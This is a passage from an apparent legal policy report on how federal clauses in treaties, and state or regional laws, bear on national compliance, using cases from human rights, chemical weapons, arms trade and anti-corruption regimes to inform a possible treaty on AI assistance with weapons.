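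By then, US Senator John Bricker was campaigning for a constitutional amendment to limit the treaty power, partly because he feared that human rights treaties would let the federal government override state laws, including segregation laws. The Eisenhower administration announced in 1953 that it would not join the human rights covenants. The amendment narrowly failed in the Senate, but in later decades presidents who sent human rights treaties to the Senate usually proposed wording to reassure the states.

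When the United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992, it attached an understanding about federalism. An understanding states how a country interprets a treaty term, without claiming to change it. This one says that the federal government will implement the Covenant where it has jurisdiction, and that state and local governments will do so elsewhere. For matters under state or local jurisdiction, the federal government promises to take "measures appropriate to the Federal system" so that those governments can fulfil the Covenant.

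The administration told the Senate that the understanding did not reduce what the United States owed other countries, and that the federal government would remove federal obstacles to state action. On that account, the understanding concerns which level of government carries out the treaty. The United States is still in breach if a state lacks a necessary law, but it has told its partners to expect good state laws as performance of its obligations. A similar understanding in an AI treaty would therefore help a government that wanted to cite California's statute as evidence of compliance.

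The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation by its effect, "however phrased or named", so a statement labelled an understanding can still be a reservation. In 1993 Finland objected to several of the American statements on the ICCPR and treated one of them, an understanding on discrimination, as a reservation in substance. Ten other European governments also objected, but mainly to the reservations that preserved the death penalty for juveniles and narrowed the ban on cruel treatment, not to the statement on federalism.

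Australia drew a more direct response when it ratified the ICCPR in 1980 with a reservation about how it would apply Article 50 in its federal system. The Netherlands said it could accept the reservation only on the understanding that it in no way impaired Australia's basic obligation to respect and ensure the rights of everyone in its territory. In 1984 Australia replaced the reservation with a milder declaration that federal, state and territory authorities would carry out the treaty according to their respective powers. That declaration was in place when Nicholas Toonen complained about Tasmania, but Australia was still found to have breached the treaty.

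The United States made stronger statements on two UN crime treaties that have no federal clause. In its reservation to the convention on transnational organised crime, which it ratified in 2005, it said that both federal and state criminal laws "must be considered", and it excluded a narrow category of "highly localized activity" that federal and state law might not fully cover. Its reservation to the convention against corruption, a year later, uses much of the same language but also excludes preventive measures for state and local officials where federal law does not reach them. This larger exclusion affects what the convention's peer reviewers can fault.

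Both reservations are useful precedents for a government that wants to offer state law as evidence, because they make clear to other parties that the country relies only partly on federal law to comply. They are also quite specific about the gap in coverage. A treaty partner can learn from the organised-crime reservation which cases the United States might fail to cover and why. The single sentence attached to the Budapest Convention gives less detail.

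Duncan Hollis argued in *Executive Federalism* (2006) that the executive branch had been limiting American treaty commitments for the sake of the states even though the courts had not required it to. A federalism reservation may therefore reflect a limit on Congress's power, but a foreign government should expect that it more often reflects a federal decision not to act.

### The federal clause in the first AI treaty

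Drafters of an AI weapons treaty could borrow from one binding text on AI, a framework convention meant to keep the technology consistent with human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention does not ban assistance with weapons or cover national defence, but it requires parties to address risks from private developers and has a federal clause.

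Article 33(1) lets a federal state reserve the right to take on obligations in a way that fits its "fundamental principles" on relations between the central government and the constituent states, provided that the convention applies to the central government. Article 33(2) covers provisions that fall under the jurisdiction of constituent states, where the constitution does not require those states to legislate. The federal government must inform the states' authorities of these provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

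Austria, for example, could not rely on the second paragraph, because its constitution obliges its Länder (states) to carry out treaties in their own areas of authority. If one of them fails to do so in time, the power to act passes to the federal government. The Länder are therefore "obliged by the constitutional system" to act, and merely encouraging them would not be enough.

Much of Article 33's wording comes from the Budapest Convention, but the article omits two of the older treaty's safeguards. The Budapest reservation covers only one chapter, whereas Article 33 refers to obligations under the whole AI convention. Article 33 also lacks the rule against using the reservation to exclude or substantially diminish the main duties, and instead requires only that the central government apply the convention itself. A federation could conceivably bring its central agencies into line, write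 to each governor encouraging compliance, and claim to have met its obligations.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report narrows this somewhat. It explains the clause as a way to bring in as many countries as possible, and requires any variation in coverage to rest on the constitution or on fundamental principles about the division of powers. But it also describes the problem as measures that a federal state "may be unable to require its constituent States" to adopt. That description fits the United States, where Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass anything, but it omits that Congress could regulate developers directly, without the state legislatures. Other parties could reasonably argue that a country with that power has no constitutional difficulty to accommodate, and the text does not clearly settle whether they are right.

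Article 34 lets a country make the federal-clause reservation in Article 33 when it signs or ratifies, and allows no other reservation. The United States therefore could not write its own version, although it had done so for the organised-crime and corruption conventions. It could still add an understanding that did not change the treaty's legal effect.

Article 32 may offer a second way to leave out part of a country, since it lets a party specify the territories to which the convention applies. According to the explanatory report, excluding a territory without a valid reason is improper, but one of its examples of a valid reason is "different legal systems applying in matters dealt with" in the convention. That is close to the CISG's test for joining province by province, and a Canadian lawyer might well try to use it to exclude a province. So far Ukraine has used Article 32 to exclude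 territory under Russian occupation, which is a very different case.

The convention is some way from taking effect. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late October, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed no other ratifications. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June. They include three federations, the United States, Canada and Switzerland, as well as Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose constitution leaves most powers to its two entities. Australia and Mexico took part in the negotiations but have not signed.

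The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count toward those three. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

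No signatory had used the federal clause by late October. The Dutch government's entry lists statements from only the EU, Norway and Ukraine, none of them under Article 33. The United States, Canada and Switzerland signed without a reservation, but each can still make one if it ratifies. Because the United States rejected international AI controls at the Security Council in September, Canada or Switzerland is more likely to be the first to test the clause.

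If a federation does use the clause, reviewers may have trouble finding out what its states have done. Each party must report within two years on how it gives effect to its duties on public authorities and private developers. But Article 33 does not include the right, found in the New York Convention, to demand a statement of provincial law. The meeting of the parties will set the format of the reports and can examine the effects of reservations, so it could address this by asking federations for a list of state measures.

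The 2024 UN Convention against Cybercrime has no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's Article 41. The Council of the European Union (2025) lists the provisions that expressly allow reservations, none of which concerns federations, and notes that the treaty has no general article on reservations. Without such an article, a country may make any reservation compatible with the treaty's object and purpose under the ordinary law of treaties. A federation could therefore write its own reservation, and the other parties could object to it.

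### One missing law under different clauses

Suppose a treaty banning weapons assistance requires every party to make developers test powerful models for biological risk before release. A few American states have such a rule, but Congress has not passed one. A developer in Nevada, which has no such rule, releases an untested model to customers across the country.

If the treaty has an article like the ICCPR's Article 50, the United States is in breach. The laws of other states show partial performance, which might lead a reviewer to criticize it less harshly. A clause like the New York Convention's gives the same result, because Congress could have legislated and the duty was therefore federal. Under the Budapest wording, the United States would have to argue, with little apparent chance of success, that a product on sale nationwide was a local matter, or that leaving out the only rule for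 developers did not substantially diminish its duties.

Under the CISG's wording, the gap is no longer a breach if the United States never extended the treaty to Nevada. It might also not be a breach under Article 33 of the AI convention, if the other parties accept the American view of what a federal government is "unable to require". Under the New York Convention's clause, a gap in Canada would not be a breach either if the testing duty belongs to the provinces.

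Where the clause does excuse the gap, it also changes what the national government has to prove. Under the New York Convention's wording, a Canadian official would need to produce the recommendation to the provinces, with its date and some sign that it was favourable. A strong Ontario statute would be a welcome sign that the treaty is working, but the federal government would have complied without it. The proof of compliance is therefore correspondence, which is easy to assemble, but a reviewer could learn very little from it about whether anyone in Canada can get help with a pathogen from a chatbot.

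Even this light duty would be a problem for a federal government that opposes state regulation, because it would have to send its states a favourable opinion on rules it wants removed.

### Wider membership and unequal duties

Supporters of federal clauses argue that they bring in countries that would otherwise stay out. A treaty that binds the American federal government and most of what it regulates is worth more than one the Senate never approves. A clause also makes a federation state the limits of its commitment in advance, so its partners can decide whether to accept them.

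It is harder to show that these clauses lead federations to join treaties. Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States all joined the ICCPR, which allows no exception for federations. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights, which has a federal clause, in 1977 but has never ratified it. Federalism is evidently one obstacle among several, so a clause that removes that obstacle may not lead a country to join. The Budapest Convention is better evidence for supporters of these clauses, since the US government presented the federal reservation as one of the reservations that let it join without new legislation.

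Federal clauses were already regularly criticised for creating unequal duties when Yuen-li Liang wrote *Colonial Clauses and Federal Clauses in United Nations Multilateral Instruments* (1951) and Robert Looper wrote *"Federal State" Clauses in Multilateral Instruments* (1955–56). Under a generous federal clause, a federation commits only to the parts of a treaty that its constitution assigns to the central government, yet it expects full performance from a unitary country such as France, which has committed to the whole treaty.

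Under Article XIV of the New York Convention, obligations are reciprocal, so a country may invoke the treaty against others only to the extent that it is itself bound to apply it. Reservations work similarly in general treaty law. When a country limits its obligations with a reservation, other parties can usually rely on the same limit in their dealings with it. Reciprocity is fair enough for arbitration, where each side mainly wants its own companies' awards enforced, but it is of no use in a ban on help with biological weapons. If one American state leaves a gap, France gains nothing from being allowed a matching gap, and a pathogen made with the help of an untested model could reach both countries. The main weapons treaties contain no federal clauses, which seems a good reason not to include one in a treaty on AI.

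A federation that cannot command its states can ask them to accept treaty duties by compact. Edward Swaine's *Does Federalism Constrain the Treaty Power?* (2003) suggested such compacts after seriously considering the possibility that the limits on commanding state governments apply to treaties too. Compacts would be better evidence of compliance than a letter of recommendation, because each consenting state would have accepted a duty that it could not drop simply by ignoring Washington. They would also be slow to arrange, and any state that refused would still leave a gap.

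## How weapons treaties have worked in federal countries

None of the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade has a federal clause, so the federations that joined had to decide which level of government would pass the laws. Most passed a national statute. US states and Belgian regions, however, have affected how their countries carried out a treaty.

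### What the chemical and biological weapons treaties require

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Article VII of the Convention, which covers domestic law, is reproduced in *Article VII National Implementation Measures* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. It requires each party to adopt the measures needed to carry out the Convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Each party must pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies anywhere on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids countries to do. Those laws must also apply to its nationals abroad.

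The phrase "constitutional processes" concerns how a country adopts its measures, and the wording doesn't support reading it as even a small federal clause. The duty to adopt those measures has no exception for matters that belong to states or provinces. A federation also can't add an exception when it joins, because *Article XXII Reservations* rules out any reservation to the Convention's articles. The United States therefore could not exclude a narrow category of local conduct, as it later did with the organised-crime convention.

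Article VII also requires each party to designate a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and the other parties, and to inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The National Authority doesn't have to write or enforce those laws, so it can report a provincial statute. But it has to know that the statute exists, and it answers for the whole country. The Director-General of the OPCW reports to the members on countries' progress in implementing the article, as in the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

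Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention uses the same phrase about constitutional processes but is much less detailed. Each party must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological weapons within its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control (University of Oregon copy of the article). Article IV does not mention criminal law, a national authority or a duty to notify anyone. Since 1991 the parties have been able to declare their legislation on a yearly form, but submitting it is a political commitment and many countries don't do so.

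The biological treaty is less strict than the chemical treaty about the form a country's measures take. A province's laboratory safety rules could count as a measure to prevent the development of weapons, even if breaking them is not a crime. But the chemical treaty gives a country a regular way to show its laws to the other parties. A ban on AI assistance with weapons that copied Article IV of the biological treaty would leave a federation free to rely on state law, but would give it few occasions to use that law to prove compliance.

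Australia, Canada, Germany and India all passed national statutes to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did so for a practical reason: the Convention requires chemical companies to declare what they produce and accept international inspectors, which is much easier to arrange under one law. The US Congress passed a statute in 1998, and in 2014 the Supreme Court had to decide how much of the Convention's subject matter that statute had left to the states.

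### Bond and the poisoned doorknob

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Lansdale, Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, on Amazon. Both can kill in high enough doses, though Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash. She went to Haynes's home at least 24 times between November 2006 and June 2007 and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

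Haynes called the local police repeatedly, and they did nothing. When she found powder on her mailbox, they told her to call the post office. Federal postal inspectors set up cameras and filmed Bond stealing an envelope and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

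Bond argued that her chemicals were not "chemical weapons" within the meaning of the 1998 statute, and that if they were, the statute exceeded the powers of Congress. Marquette University Law School's *US Supreme Court Review* (2014) explains that in the second argument she asked the justices to overrule *Missouri v. Holland*, the migratory birds case that lets Congress pass laws to carry out treaties. The government had told the trial court that it was not relying on the power to regulate interstate commerce, so the treaty power alone had to support the prosecution.

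All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Six of them, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. The statute's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical used for a purpose that is not peaceful, which on its face includes what Bond did. Roberts wrote that the definition would also catch a parent who thinks of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar. Because ordinary crime is mainly the business of the states, the six would not assume that Congress had meant to take over so much of it without a clear sign in the text, and they found none.

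Much of this reasoning relied on state law. Roberts described the Convention as "agnostic between enforcement at the state versus federal level", and relied on the words "constitutional processes" in Article VII. Congress could therefore leave "purely local crimes" to the states. Roberts added that the laws of Pennsylvania, and of every other state, were sufficient to prosecute Bond, and named Pennsylvania's offences of simple assault, reckless endangerment and harassment. Prosecutors there had charged another woman with these offences for feeding her husband and daughter burritos laced with prescription drugs. He noted in a footnote that Pennsylvania's own law against weapons of mass destruction covers chemical agents, but that the state authorities had apparently decided it did not fit Bond's case.

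Three justices agreed with the result for other reasons. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond, so they had to reach the constitutional question. Scalia, joined by Thomas, argued that the Constitution lets Congress help the President *make* treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but gives it no extra power to implement them. He would have repudiated *Missouri v. Holland*. Thomas added that treaties may deal only with relations between nations, not with purely domestic matters. Alito accepted that controlling real chemical weapons is a proper subject for a treaty, but thought the Convention exceeded the treaty power if it obliged the United States to criminalise conduct like Bond's.

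If a Supreme Court majority adopted Justice Scalia's view, Congress would have to base each treaty statute on another of its powers, and state law would matter more as evidence of compliance where Congress could not legislate. The commerce power would probably be enough for frontier AI, so the change would matter less there.

### Could state criminal law have been the implementing measure?

Soon after the decision, the legal scholar Jean Galbraith pointed out that *Bond* left a possible gap between what the Convention prohibits and what the federal statute punishes. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* accepts the point but argues that the gap does not threaten to put the United States in breach, because the Convention allows any level of government to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) argues more simply that the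 Convention never required a criminal statute broad enough to cover Bond's conduct.

The simpler answer is risky because the treaty defines a chemical weapon as broadly as the statute does, and Roberts expressly declined to interpret the Convention. Even if he had interpreted it, an American court's reading would not bind the other parties. So if another government had complained, the better defence would have been that Pennsylvania law already made the poisoning a crime. Subnational law would then have served as evidence of compliance with a weapons treaty, though only for conduct at the edge of what the treaty covers.

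The facts make the case slightly awkward evidence. Pennsylvania's laws were sufficient, but its police ignored Haynes's complaints, its prosecutors charged Bond only over harassing calls and letters, and it was federal inspectors who caught Bond. A treaty body would not have learned any of this from the state's penal code.

State criminal law alone could not have implemented the whole Chemical Weapons Convention. A person who secretly makes sarin but hurts nobody has not committed assault, though the Convention is meant to prevent exactly this. Some states, like Pennsylvania, have laws on weapons of mass destruction that may cover such a person, but the United States would have had to show that every state and territory had one. State criminal law also rarely applies to an American who makes a nerve agent in another country, and separate state laws would have been a poor way to organise inspections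 of chemical plants. The federal statute covers all three. State law was acceptable for what the federal statute left out because little was left and every state already had the relevant crimes.

An AI treaty would divide differently between state and federal law. Every state punishes murder and assault, so a person who poisoned somebody with a model's help would face state charges almost anywhere. But those laws don't cover the company that released the model, and the main rule of a weapons-assistance ban would need to apply to such companies.

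### Why the American stockpile took until 2023

State law can also hinder compliance with a treaty. When the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, the United States had more than 30,000 tons of chemical agents at eight sites in eight states and on Johnston Atoll, a federally run island in the Pacific. The Convention required it to destroy all of them by 29 April 2007, but the Army did not finish until July 2023.

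The Army had planned to burn the weapons, which required permits under federal waste and air pollution laws that state agencies largely administer. Congress also barred the Secretary of Defense from starting to destroy the munitions at a site until the measures required by its permits are in place, "as approved by the appropriate State regulatory agencies" (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012). A state regulator could therefore delay the country in carrying out a treaty, but only because Congress had given it that power.

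The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was following the problem before the treaty existed. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990) found that the Army would miss Congress's 1997 deadline and that the estimated cost had doubled from $1.7 billion to over $3.4 billion. The Army blamed stricter environmental rules, budget cuts and operational delays. GAO also cited strong opposition from citizens in some states and the Army's failure to allow enough time for permits, which made the permit delays partly the Army's fault.

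In testimony two years later, GAO reported that several states had passed or were considering laws that could delay or prevent the construction of incinerators. Kentucky's law, for instance, required proof that the technology had already worked in a comparable plant before a permit could be issued. The Army had weakened its own position by beginning preliminary construction at Anniston, Alabama, before it asked the public for comments. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1992) recorded continuing delays with two state permits.

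The Army built its prototype incinerator on Johnston Atoll, where no state government had any authority, and the project also ran late. By May 1992 the incinerator had completed only two of four planned test phases. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* later attributed its low destruction rates to unplanned maintenance. State permits may have affected the schedule at other sites, but they could not have caused the delay on Johnston Atoll.

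By the end of January 2000, the Army had destroyed 17.7 percent of the U.S. chemical weapons stockpile. GAO expected the Army could destroy about 90 percent by the treaty's 2007 deadline. The other 10 percent was in doubt because Colorado and Kentucky, two of the states with stockpiles, did not accept incineration. This is the clearest instance of state opposition putting the treaty deadline at risk, although Congress also contributed in 1996, when it stopped funding for incinerators in those two states and told the Defense Department to look for alternatives.

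The Army did not destroy 90 percent of the stockpile until January 2012, nearly five years later than forecast, and did so at sites where the states had eventually let it proceed. Permits, lawsuits, technical trouble and poor management all contributed to the delay. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007) found that the responsible agency had a yearly performance measure for its next interim goal but none linked to completing the destruction. At Newport, Indiana, the Army neutralised the nerve agent with chemicals, so it did not need an incinerator, but it then had to find somewhere to treat the wastewater. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* describes a plan to send the wastewater to a DuPont plant in New Jersey, which raised concerns about safety and cost. DuPont dropped the plan in January 2007.

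Roughly speaking, state objections to incineration explain much of why the United States took until 2023 to destroy the last tenth of its chemical weapons stockpile, but much less of why the rest was late. Even for the last tenth, Congress could have overruled the states and chose not to. It had a respectable reason, since Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to give the highest priority to people's safety and to protecting the environment. The state regulators were arguably carrying out that requirement while delaying the destruction that the treaty also required.

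State law sometimes conflicted with the federal program for destroying chemical weapons. Colorado sued to enforce its hazardous-waste rules against the Army, which was still storing the weapons at Pueblo. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against Colorado because federal law on destroying the stockpile preempted the state's rules.

### What the other parties made of the delay

The Convention's interim targets required the United States to destroy 45 percent of its stockpile by April 2004. The United States asked for more time and received an extension to December 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO: U.S. May Miss Chemical Destruction Deadline*. In April 2006 the American representative asked to move the final deadline to April 2012, the latest date the Convention allows, and told the other members that the United States did not expect to meet that deadline either. Inside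 Defense reported that the members agreed to extensions for both the United States and Russia but added an inspection requirement.

No further extension was possible after 2012. In December 2011 the parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to require the countries still holding weapons to submit a detailed plan with a completion date, report on their progress and accept visits. The parties attributed the delay to reasons unrelated to those countries' commitment to the treaty, but they did not excuse the United States on the ground that Kentucky or Colorado had caused difficulties.

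The other parties had good reason to be patient. Inspectors could count the munitions, and the United States had announced the delay years in advance and was spending billions of dollars to finish destroying them. A federation would probably get less patience under an AI treaty, because nobody can count the dangerous answers a model has not yet given. A national government that blamed its states for a missing rule would have to offer its partners something else they could check.

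### Belgium's four systems of arms control

Belgium has gone further than other federations in giving its regions control over a subject that weapons treaties cover. In 2002 its federal government nearly collapsed over a licence to sell machine guns to Nepal, and a minister resigned. The Special Law of 12 August 2003 then moved the licensing of arms and dual-use goods (civilian items with possible military uses) to the Flemish, Walloon and Brussels-Capital Regions. University of Liège's *The Belgian Trade Control System* notes one exception, for goods from the Belgian army or police. The federal energy minister must also approve nuclear exports, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry, and arms brokers need a licence from the federal justice minister.

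The division matters because Wallonia has most of Belgium's small-arms industry and owns its best-known manufacturer, FN Herstal. So the government that decides on an export licence may also own the company applying for it.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to run a national system for controlling exports of conventional arms, and to refuse exports that would be used for genocide or war crimes. Under Belgian constitutional law it was a "mixed" treaty because it involved both federal and regional powers. The federal parliament and all the regional parliaments had to assent before Belgium could ratify it, which it did in June 2014. Any region could have delayed ratification, just as Wallonia delayed the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016.

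This process is slow, but it means that each legislature that has to carry out the treaty has formally accepted it, which is an assurance Belgium's treaty partners don't get from the United States. A region that later delays can't claim that another government made the promise.

Article 13(1) of the Arms Trade Treaty, quoted in the Stimson Center's *Taking Stock of ATT Initial Reports* (2022), gives a new party a year to report its implementing measures, including "national laws, national control lists and other regulations". Belgium's *Initial Report on Measures Undertaken to Implement the Arms Trade Treaty* (2016) explains on its first pages that the regional governments are "individually responsible" for transactions by companies and people in their territories. A table then lists a federal law of 1991 alongside a Flemish act and a Walloon decree, both of June 2012, and a Brussels ordinance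 of June 2013.

Belgium connects its regional laws through the 2003 law that divided the powers, a 2007 cooperation agreement between the federal government and the regions, and EU rules that bind all four governments. For its list of controlled goods, Flanders refers to the current version of the EU's military list, while Wallonia still used a 1993 royal decree, as amended. But every list has to include the EU list's categories, so a reviewer can be fairly sure that a tank or a missile needs a licence anywhere in Belgium. A second table names the office that issues licences in each region.

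The form's remaining questions about "the national control system" mostly have one yes-or-no box each, and Belgium answers once for the whole country. A single answer is easy to read, but a reviewer can't see from it how the regions differ or how strictly each office applies its rules. In 2019 Belgium's highest administrative court annulled a group of Walloon licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia because the region had not examined them properly. The Walloon decree itself was adequate, so a report that only listed laws would not have revealed the problem.

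Regional laws also change at different times. The Brussels Times' *Flemish Government approves new arms trade decree* reported in December 2025 that Flanders had approved a draft decree to make it easier for its companies to supply military goods. Wallonia was also working on an update, but Brussels had not begun one, according to *Reform of the Flemish Arms Trade Decree*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Under the treaty, countries have to report new measures only "when appropriate", so a table from 2016 can go out of date without any country breaching the treaty.

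The EU sometimes records Belgian law region by region. EU law lets member states require a licence for unlisted dual-use goods when the exporter suspects they are meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain other military uses. In the list published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Belgium's entry lists this rule as applying "in the Flemish Region and the Walloon Region". Like Canada's province-by-province declarations under the sales convention, the entry shows which parts of the country are covered.

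### The Resolution 1540 matrix

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. The resolution lets countries legislate "in accordance with their national procedures", so they can choose which level of government passes the laws, as they can under the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

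The Security Council's 1540 Committee keeps a table, or matrix, on each country. Each row is a measure that Resolution 1540 calls for, such as a ban on making biological weapons or a licensing system for exports. The columns cover the legal framework and enforcement, usually with separate marks for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The committee's *1540 Matrices* explains that experts fill in the table, mainly from the country's own reports, and send it to the country for comment before the committee approves it.

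An X in the matrix means the committee has found evidence of a relevant step, not that the country has fully met the obligation. A question mark means the laws cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant, and a blank means there is too little information for either mark. NA means the row does not apply. The committee insists that the matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance.

Belgium's matrix shows how this format records regional and EU law. The following entries come from a version that the 1540 Committee prepared in 2013 or later. Its approval date is blank.

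| Row in the matrix | Mark | What the entry cites |
|---|---|---|
| National licensing authority | X | The licensing offices of the Brussels-Capital, Walloon and Flemish Regions |
| Export control legislation | X | EU Regulation 428/2009 on dual-use goods, with Belgian federal laws and decrees |
| Licensing of facilities that handle biological materials | X | Two EU directives |
| Catch-all clause for unlisted goods | ? | EU Regulation 428/2009 and the federal arms law of 1991 |

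The committee accepted three regional offices as Belgium's "national" licensing authority and marked the row with an X, as it would have for a single ministry. It also lists EU law and the Euratom rules on nuclear material under "national legal framework". This suggests that the committee accepts rules made at any level of government, provided that they apply in the country.

It distinguishes less clearly between rules that apply directly and rules that require national legislation. An EU regulation binds companies directly, while a directive ordinarily tells member states to pass their own laws. The two directives in the biological row therefore show that Belgium had a duty to legislate, but not that it did so.

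The row on export control legislation has a different gap. It lists the federal arms law of 1991 but not the Flemish act or the Walloon decree of 2012, although the matrix is recent enough to mention an event from January 2013. The committee recorded the regional offices but missed the laws they worked under. Belgium may share the blame, since it submitted its own completed matrix in 2005 and would have had a chance to comment on later versions. A federal government that relies on regional laws can't count on outside experts to find them, so it has to send the experts each new act.

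## How outside reviewers have judged evidence from below the national level

The 1540 Committee records laws in its matrix but does not judge whether a country complies. Other reviewers do, and some have had to decide how much weight to give American state law. Foreign officials did this in reviews under an anti-corruption treaty and in evaluations of the rules on company ownership. A US federal agency has also audited state regulators of radioactive material for decades, and the American government describes those audits to the other parties to a nuclear treaty.

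### State criminal law in the anti-corruption review

Under the UN Convention against Corruption, officials from two other parties chosen by lot review how each country carries out the treaty. Sweden and what is now North Macedonia were the first to review the United States. Their experts worked from a questionnaire the American government completed, and they visited Washington from 5 to 7 April 2011. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which supports the reviews, published a summary in March 2012 and the full findings in its *Country Review Report of the United States of America* (2013).

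The United States had passed no new law to join the convention. It told the reviewers that existing federal and state law was adequate, given its reservations, including the one on federalism. It therefore relied on state law from the start to show compliance, but how much it relied on state law depended on the crime.

Evidence from state law was hardly needed for bribery of public officials, because federal statutes cover corruption by federal, state and local officials, and state laws only add to them. The Justice Department charged 8,203 people with public corruption between 2003 and 2009 and obtained 7,149 convictions. No federal statute makes bribery between private businesses a crime in itself, though federal prosecutors could reach some cases through the laws on mail and wire fraud. Thirty-eight states had explicitly banned it, and some others prosecuted it as fraud.

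The reviewers concluded that American criminal law met the convention's requirements overall. They found "no evidence of gaps", but said that such a complex mix of federal and state law might leave some conduct uncovered. The Americans replied that there were no gaps and that most of the Justice Department's corruption cases were against state and local officials. That reply shows how far federal law reaches into state government, but it doesn't address private bribery in the twelve states without an explicit ban.

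The twelve states without a private bribery law could not have put the United States in breach, because the convention requires countries only to consider making private bribery a crime. The review is therefore not a precedent for treating laws in 38 of 50 states as enough to satisfy a mandatory duty.

The finding of no gaps is also weaker than it sounds. UNODC's list of the people the experts met in Washington includes officials from federal departments, a federal prosecutor's office in Virginia, campaign groups, a law firm and companies such as Pfizer, but nobody from a state government. The experts had three days to consider fifty penal codes, and they seem to have learned about state law mainly from the federal government. They also accepted the American statement that the Constitution leaves commercial bribery to the states unless the crime has an additional federal element. Congress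 routinely adds such an element by requiring a link to interstate commerce, so the lack of a federal offence was more of a choice than the statement implied.

Most of the reviewers' requests concerned federal law. They wanted the United States to keep reviewing its tolerance of "facilitation payments", small sums that speed up routine official acts, and to make sure prosecutors had enough time to bring complex cases. The only request that mentioned the states was for a longer list of crimes whose proceeds count as laundered money, in federal law and in any state laws that still needed it. The reviewers also noted that American authorities had done few formal evaluations of how well their measures worked.

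A second review, the United Nations' *Executive summary* (2023) on preventing corruption and recovering stolen assets, covers measures "at the federal level only" and expressly excludes gaps specific to states and territories. Yet it also records that state law governs how companies are formed and how much they must disclose about their owners, and it names ownership as one of the remaining weaknesses in American controls on money laundering. If a treaty body reviewed AI rules at the federal level only, California's statute would not count for or against the United States.

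### A rating that outlived the rule behind it

Criminals often hide money behind companies whose real owners are hard to trace. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the main international standard for preventing this. Governments evaluate one another against its 40 Recommendations, which are not a treaty, and FATF publishes the grades. Recommendation 24 requires authorities to be able to find out quickly which people ultimately own or control a company, known as its beneficial owners. FATF rates a country's rules as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and separately grades how well they work in practice.

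American companies are formed under the laws of 56 jurisdictions, counting the states, the territories and the District of Columbia. In October 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on Recommendation 24 and gave it the lowest grade, "low", for effectiveness in this area. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) attributes this to "serious gaps in the legal framework" that kept the authorities from getting accurate ownership information.

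State law was enough on some points. Every state bans bearer shares, certificates that give ownership to whoever holds them, so FATF had no reason to ask for a federal ban. Five of the fifty states did not make lists of company directors available. In effect, the evaluators judged this gap by how many companies it affected. They gave it little weight because only one of the five was among the ten places where Americans form the most companies. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), which recounts these earlier findings, repeats that judgment.

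Congress responded by enacting the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), tens of millions of companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The Treasury issued the detailed rule in September 2022, and reporting began on 1 January 2024.

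In March 2024 FATF raised the United States' rating on Recommendation 24 by two grades, to largely compliant. An analyst from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had assessed the new rules with help from FATF's secretariat. FATF credited the United States with a "clear federal standard" and a central database that investigators could search. Companies had to correct or update their reports within 30 days, and those who deliberately broke the rules faced fines of up to $500 a day and up to two years in prison. The states' own requirements changed little, and the federal duty was added to them.

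For the upgrade, FATF assessed only the rules as written. It could hardly have examined whether they worked, because companies had been reporting for less than three months.

In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies, and Americans who owned foreign ones, from reporting ownership. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found that the exemption covered more than 99 percent of the entities previously required to report. State filings did not replace the lost information. Most states collect some names, such as those of officers or managers, but these people may not be the real owners, and requirements vary by state. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to address the resulting risk, and the Treasury disagreed.

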